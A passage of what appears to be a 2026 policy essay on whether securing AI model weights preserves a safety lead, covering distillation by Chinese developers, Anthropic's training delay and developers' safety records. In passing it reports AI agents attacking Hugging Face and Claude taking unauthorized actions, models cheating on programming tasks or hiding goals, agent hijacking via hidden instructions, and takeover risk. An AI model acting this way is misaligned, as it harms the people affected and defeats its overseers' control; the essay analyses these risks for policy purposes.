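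The developer may not know who stole the model, in which case it cannot warn the thief privately, and a public warning would tell every rival that the model had been stolen. The warning would also have to identify the model clearly enough for the thief to recognise it, which OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack might not have done.

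## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026: losing a lead without losing the weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival can use it to copy some of a model's abilities through a customer account, without breaking into the developer's systems to steal the weights. American companies and officials allege that Chinese developers have done this on an enormous scale since late 2024. If they are right, the United States has been losing part of its lead without losing the weights, and guarding weights protects less of that lead than Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

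### What distillation copies

The developer of the weaker model sends thousands or millions of prompts to the stronger one (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains the weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. The student assigns each token in an answer a probability, p, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of −ln p over all the answers. If training raises a token's probability from 10% to 90%, the amount that token adds to the total falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

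Stealing a model's weights gives a rival everything that distillation does, and more. A customer normally sees only the words the model outputs. A thief with the weights can also see the probability the model assigned to every other word, which makes each answer more useful for training, and nobody can cut off the thief's access.

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The whole model | Selected skills, in a model of its own |
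| What the rival needs | A way into the developer's systems, and chips to run the model | Customer accounts, a fairly good model and chips to train it |
| Models at risk | All, including unreleased ones | Only those the rival can use |
| How the developer can stop it | By cutting the connection before the copying finishes | By closing accounts, though new ones may replace them |

Distilling a narrow skill may take little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could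 leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Rivals can use a teacher model for more than its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers as part of training its own models. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

A rival would pay about $1.5 million for thirty million training answers of 2,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. But the rival still needs a capable student model and the chips to train it, and AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

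### The accusations and the Chinese response

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

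A larger campaign followed. Anthropic told two senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach. The pattern shows up only when somebody notices that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests.

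On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

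The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. By 20 July, Moonshot was showing K3 at a Shanghai conference (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within seven weeks.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China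 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the US agencies gave no evidence.

Chinese officials had been milder in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

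The complaint about evidence has some merit. The agencies said that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and more than half a year after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so.

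Anthropic has more specific evidence. It traced requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic competes with these companies and advocates tighter limits on selling them chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers so that the data is less useful. A company would have to be very sure before altering answers, since a mistake would mean quietly giving worse answers to a paying customer.

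### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic expects the models that rivals distill from its own to lack its safeguards. Neither a distiller nor a weight thief gets Anthropic's filters and monitors, but the thief gets a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. A distilled model learns refusals from the teacher only if the distiller sends requests that the teacher refuses and then trains on the replies. If the distiller asks mostly about programming and reasoning, the training data will contain few refusals.

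The distiller can also add restrictions. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, that distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model neutral and truthful.

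Misalignment is less certain to carry over through distillation than through stolen weights. The student model starts from different weights and learns only from the teacher's answers. If those answers include cheating on programming tasks, the student may well learn to cheat, but it might not pick up a goal that the teacher hides well. The student may also have faults of its own, which the original developer's safety tests would not have caught.

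Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so abilities they extract from a closed model can reach anyone. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is too much for a laptop but manageable for many companies and any government. However, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that some Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

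Armed forces can also use distilled abilities. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

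Even Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have kept up through talent and gaps in US export controls as well as distillation. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States bans from sale to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in data centres in South-East Asia, which US chip export rules do not cover. These routes matter because China makes few advanced chips of its own. Anthropic quotes an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

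Some Chinese advances could hardly have come from copying answers. A teacher model's answers about law or programming don't reveal how its developers designed its cache, the working memory that holds what the model has read so far. DeepSeek has published several ways to shrink this cache. According to *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog insufferable.dev, a million tokens took up 389 gigabytes in DeepSeek's first model and 890 megabytes in a recent one, about 437 times less. The blogger adds that Western companies have been copying DeepSeek's methods.

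Rankings also suggest that Chinese developers do more than imitate. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, noted that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had topped a global ranking for programming by AI agents, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model trained only to copy one other model would be unlikely to overtake it, though a model that learned from several others and had further training of its own might.

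Distillation has probably been a valuable shortcut for teams that were already good, but there is not enough public evidence to call it the main reason the gap has narrowed. If Washington is right that it is, the gap should widen quickly if American companies block distillation. It would still be hard to tell how much of the change was due to the block, because other restrictions are tightening at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

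### How large the lead is now

Some estimates of the American lead are in months, and others are percentage differences in performance. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It has also compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given his own estimate. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarises, compares performance directly and finds that the gap has largely closed. Bloomberg Intelligence also gives percentages, as does *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) from China Daily, another state-run newspaper.

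| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Amodei | 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | 2026 report | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
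| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. Suppose the best American model scores 95 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 2.7% less, or 92.4. The Chinese model then makes about 50% more mistakes, and an American model may have reached 92.4 six months earlier.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that estimates in months depend on how the analyst handles the time between releases. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 150 on an index, and American models scored 148 ten months ago and 153 six months ago. The gap is six months if the analyst compares the Chinese model with the better American one, ten months if with the weaker one, and a little over eight if the analyst draws a straight line between the two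 American scores. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves.

Public tests also leave out models that developers have not released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Most of the evidence fits an overall US lead of about six months, give or take a few. The leading American companies are much closer to one another.

### Algorithmic secrets

A developer can also lose its lead through leaks of unpublished methods. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets gives a rough estimate of what such methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power to build an equally good model, and one whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much. For a country short of chips,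 stealing a year's worth of methods could be like nearly tripling its supply.

RAND identified 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The experts it consulted considered it highly feasible for attackers at every skill level to spy through people and to exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. RAND thinks most developers could take basic precautions at little cost. Keeping methods from the most capable states might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to interfere with daily work more than equally strong protection for weights would, because a developer can keep weights in a few secure places.

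A thief can work out some of a developer's methods from its model's weights. RAND therefore treats suitable protection for the weights as part of protecting the methods.

### How much of the lead the weights protect

The holder's lead depends on the fastest way to catch up that is still open to a determined rival. Suppose a rival would be one month behind with stolen weights, six months behind with distillation and stolen methods, and 18 months behind with neither. Securing only the weights would leave the holder six months ahead, and stopping only distillation and leaks of methods would leave it one month ahead. It would need to do both to keep the full 18-month lead.

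In this example, guarding the weights saves five months of the lead. That could be decisive if the safety work takes four months, but not enough if the work takes eight. It is also far short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner thought would leave a reasonable margin.

Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes how the United States might get a lead of that length, although it focuses on chips and distillation rather than stolen weights. In one scenario, the United States closes gaps in its export controls and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it fails to, and China trails by only a few months. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

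Anthropic gives no calculation to support the figure of 12 to 24 months, and it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. It says much more about how a long lead would strengthen democracies than about how developers would use the time to make models safe, though it expects a larger lead to help the United States influence AI safety in China.

The short lead already creates pressure to race, even without theft. Chen and Li report that in September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

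The case for guarding weights becomes much stronger once a developer has a secret model that speeds up AI research. Rivals can distil only models they can use, so they can't distil one that its developer keeps to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Suppose the developer has a six-month lead and the secret model makes its overall progress three times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the developer has made 18 months' worth of progress and the rival six, so the lead has grown from six months to 18.

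Stealing the weights at that point could save the rival most of those 18 months and speed up its research, while stealing a model already on sale would save it about six months. Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding today's commercial models much more than the case for guarding against the theft Aschenbrenner feared most.

Keeping a model secret only partly protects a lead. Spies could still pass on the methods behind it, and outsiders might find a way to use it, as the forum members did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. A company that needs revenue will eventually want to sell its best models. MiniMax switched to distilling Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release, so rivals would probably start to close the gap soon after the secret model, or a successor built with its help, went on sale.

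## Anthropic's 2026 training delay: spending a lead on safety

A lead improves safety only if the leading developer is willing to give some of it up. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, so the decision is a fairly direct test of whether a leading developer will give up some of its lead for safety.

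### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

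He had seen little point in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time. By 2026 he thought they could learn a great deal from the models they had. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment. He wanted companies to slow down together, so that none would lose its commercial position.

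In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones, and let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei still opposed stopping altogether because he thought a pause was unachievable, would deny people great benefits and might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first.

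StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the essay's explanation of the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not suffered a safety or security incident and had no credible reason to suspect one.

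Earlier incidents had already changed Anthropic's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic's lead may have let it be cautious without falling behind, but it seems the company needed visible failures, including a rival's, to persuade it to use that lead.

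### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic delayed only the large training run and continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Meanwhile, the company was setting up tightly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, replacing outside software with its own, and removing training data that might teach models bad behaviour.

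Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others.

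Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay gives safety researchers time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help build a successor. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

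Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and an eighth to a quarter of the six- to 12-month lead he thinks American models have over Chinese ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The delay did not seem to worry investors, though the shares may have risen for other reasons.

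Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham delay. A third, Roger Dearnaley, thought Anthropic could slow down because Chinese companies were falling behind and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn. If Dearnaley is right, the delay fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions when its rivals fall further behind. It would then be much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival two weeks behind.

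### Why a six-week delay gains two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would gain weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

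For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI able to do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
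| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI able to do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The training delay has a small effect because it happens once and holds up only one part of the work. Researchers can keep looking for better methods, then use them all when the big run starts in January. They can also keep improving existing models through further training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think further training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can fully automate AI research.

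The 14-day wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before it. In 14 days with the older model, researchers do work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose nearly five days. After three models they have lost two weeks, and after six they have lost four. These figures are invented, but each wait sets research back by less than 14 days because researchers keep working with the older model.

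Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to look further ahead in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

These estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, but the delay also serves other purposes. It gave Anthropic at least six more weeks to repair its defences before there were new weights to steal. The staff Anthropic moved to safety work will also stay there after January.

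Anthropic's research methods could still be stolen during the delay. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that keeps improving its methods while limiting its training runs accumulates unused progress that a thief could take. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar objection to plans that only block dangerous models, since bad actors could steal a company's discoveries even if it never built a dangerous model.

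Slowing down may shrink a company's lead by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. At that rate, it could do six weeks of the Chinese company's work in a little over three.

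### How much time would be enough?

Even at 90 days, Amodei's waiting period would gain an estimated five months at most, well short of the extra year or two he asked for in September. Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power would gain about a year. They expect that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year setting up longer-lasting controls.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI helps them. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would restart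 as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can reliably measure. If Lifland is right, Anthropic could use its whole lead on safety and still not finish. Guarding the weights would still keep a dangerous model out of other hands while governments negotiated, but it could not preserve enough time to solve alignment. The case for protecting a lead is strongest if alignment takes months or a few years, which is close to Amodei's more hopeful estimate.

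Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, objects to the strategy that gave Anthropic its lead. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top". Anthropic competes at the frontier, adopts good safety practices and uses its success to make other companies copy them. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says after a few such messages, the companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

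Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work, but thinks it makes competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is not worth it if the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes they are. He adds that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

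Amodei concedes that being in front speeds up the whole field and that a company can still influence others from second place, but he thinks leading gives it more influence. Whether Anthropic's six weeks are a net gain for safety therefore depends partly on how much its earlier haste had shortened the time available to everyone. Dearnaley's comment shows how a company's trust in its own caution can also justify speed. Stopping alone looks like a mistake to a company that thinks things will go well 80% of the time if it finishes first and only 60% of the time if a rival does.

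A developer can also do more safety work without giving up its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51% without delaying new capabilities. In the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowers the chance by no more than one further percentage point. These results depend on how much extra computing power improves safety, which is hard to know. Anthropic had already made customers wait by September, when it paused new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

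### Security slows research too

Anthropic can fix many of its security problems once, but strong protection hinders research for as long as it is in place. Researchers have to wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools. They see less of one another's work and may not be able to take large amounts of data out of a secure area. Replacing outside software takes engineers' time and can introduce new weaknesses, because fewer people have used the replacement and found its faults.

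These restrictions could slow safety research more than capabilities research. Much safety work means trying to make the most capable model misbehave, testing monitors against it or studying its internal activity. Safety researchers therefore need broad access to the model that the security team most wants to restrict. The evaluators Amodei wants inside every company also need access, and a spy could recruit or impersonate any of them.

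If strong security slows all of a developer's research by 20% for a year, the developer loses 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would shorten the lead by six months, the security protects more lead than it uses only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. If a theft would shorten the lead by 15 months, because the model is secret and greatly speeds up AI research, the threshold falls to 16 percentage points.

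A developer also needs a longer lead if security measures slow its safety work. Eight months of safety work would take 10 months at 80% of normal speed, and 16 months if limits on access cut the speed in half. Even a developer that prevents rivals from stealing its models could therefore lose its lead before finishing the work.

Aschenbrenner replies that the country gains even if security slows its researchers to 90% of full speed. At that speed, eight months of safety work would take just under nine, though he gave the 90% figure as an illustration, not a measurement. He conceded that security might put a single company at a disadvantage, but a law requiring the same security of every leading developer would remove that disadvantage.

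Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, takes a middle position in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that companies cannot protect everything from the best state hackers without unacceptable sacrifices, such as slowing their research by half or losing researchers to a competitor. He would therefore concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models and give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which leak too easily.

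Few people need direct access to a model's weights. Most researchers only need to send the model requests, and some need to train it further, but they can do both through a controlled connection. Brundage imagines data centres where several people must approve any transfer of weights and the cables carry only approved kinds of data, at limited speeds. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already guard extremely valuable cryptographic keys in a similar way while billions of people rely on them. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for the technology and share it, so that each company does not have to develop its own.

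This seems the best use of a limited security budget, but it would still hinder safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal activity need data beyond its answers, and that data could reveal something about the weights, so they would probably have to do more of their work inside the data centre. Rivals could also still catch up using stolen methods, so Brundage's plan protects less of the lead than Aschenbrenner wanted to keep.

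Security that stops everyone except the best state hackers is still worth having. Suppose a model's owner and five thieves would each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 47%. If better security keeps out four of the thieves, it falls to 19%. The difference would be smaller if all the copies shared a dangerous flaw, but keeping the weights from criminals would still prevent many kinds of deliberate misuse. A state that stole the weights would also have its own reasons to keep them from terrorists and rival governments.

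The same defences reduce the number of groups able to sabotage a model, for instance by slipping harmful examples into its training data. Sabotage may be easier than theft even in a well-guarded data centre, because the developer can restrict outgoing data much more tightly than the large amounts that must come in. Partial protection does much less to preserve the developer's lead, since the governments most likely to get past it are also the ones with enough chips to catch up.

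## Are the likely thieves less careful than the developer?

The case for guarding a lead assumes that the holder would use a model more carefully than whoever might steal it. The evidence is uneven because American developers publish a good deal about their safety work, Chinese developers publish less, and criminals and secret government projects publish nothing. Even a well-documented developer can be hard to judge. In 2026 Anthropic delayed a large training run for safety reasons, but it also dropped a promise to stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

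### Three kinds of care

Safety practice is the everyday work of testing a model for faults, restricting what it can reach and watching what it does. Willingness to stop means being willing to withdraw a model, or delay the next one, when the results are bad or too uncertain to rely on. Restraint means not using a model to repress people, attack other countries or seize power, even when the model works well.

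An organisation can have one of these without the others. A secret police force might test its models rigorously, refuse to use any it could not control, and then use a reliable one to find dissidents. A company might turn down all military work but skip tests to release a product before a competitor does.

If alignment is hard, the main danger is a model that its user cannot control, so the user's safety practice and willingness to stop matter most. Restraint in using the model matters more if alignment goes well, because the model will then do what its user wants.

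### How each thief would probably use the model

A state that wanted to catch up in AI research would probably give the weights to one of its leading companies. Selling or publishing the model could reveal the theft, so the company would most likely keep it in its own data centres, where the model could write code, produce training data and grade the answers of the company's other models. The company would start from its normal safety practices, but secrecy would weaken them because few employees could know where the model came from and the company could hardly ask outside testers to examine it. The government would probably decide whether to stop.

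An army or intelligence service would want the model for hacking, surveillance or weapons. Amodei wrote in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces and its Ministry of State Security. Stealing weights would be a faster way to get such a model. Armed forces want reliable weapons, and they often keep sensitive systems off the internet, which would make it harder for a misaligned model to escape. But a model that attacks foreign networks needs a connection, and an agency whose job is surveillance or war is less likely to show restraint than any other kind of care.

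A company that stole a rival's model on its own account would also have to hide the theft, or risk a lawsuit and criminal charges. It would probably use the model for research and sell the resulting products. Those products would still have to satisfy customers and regulators, so a well-run rival might be about as careful as the developer, at least in what it sells.

Criminals would use the model for break-ins, fraud and extortion, or sell access to it. They would have little reason to test anything except its usefulness, and would stop when it no longer made money or the police caught them. How much they would gain from stealing it depends on what they can already download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, compared Moonshot's open-weight model with the best American ones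 in July. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious level of break-in, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released closed models.

The testers had switched off the American models' outside filters, so these results are close to what a thief would get. At least in July, a criminal group with a stolen American model would have been much more dangerous than one with a free Chinese model.

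Someone who publishes the weights may not plan to use them. The outcome then depends on everyone who downloads them, including the least careful. But publication also lets independent researchers look for faults, which a secretive thief would not allow. Amodei's statement responds to an open letter in which technology companies argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the public would take years.

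### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

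In the table, "safety framework" means a company's published plan for managing severe risks, and "existential safety" means its preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
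| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI differ by about twice as much as those averages do. By this measure, if Alibaba stole a model from xAI, the thief would be slightly more careful than the developer. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better than both Meta and xAI on current harms, which covers safety tests and known incidents.

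The index measures openness as well as care. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It could not judge how well companies protect their weights, a subject they rarely discuss in public. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and companies earned credit on one indicator just for answering. They earned credit on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. Moonshot is not among the nine companies. The experts graded the evidence before American developers admitted that their models had attacked real organisations.

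### US government tests of Chinese models

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's best open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

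The model resisted hijacking well. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent work for the attacker. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than those based on leading American models. Chinese developers evidently differ from one another and may be improving.

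The comparison of refusals is not quite fair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters that run alongside. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use in its service. Some of the difference might therefore come from the American developers' filters, which a thief would not get by stealing a model's weights.

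CAISI also has a mission to advance American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral judge, although its favourable results on hijacking suggest that it did not simply look for faults. More fundamentally, these tests measure how a model responds to users with bad intentions. They are weak evidence of whether Z.ai would notice that a model was misaligned, or stop using it for research if it did.

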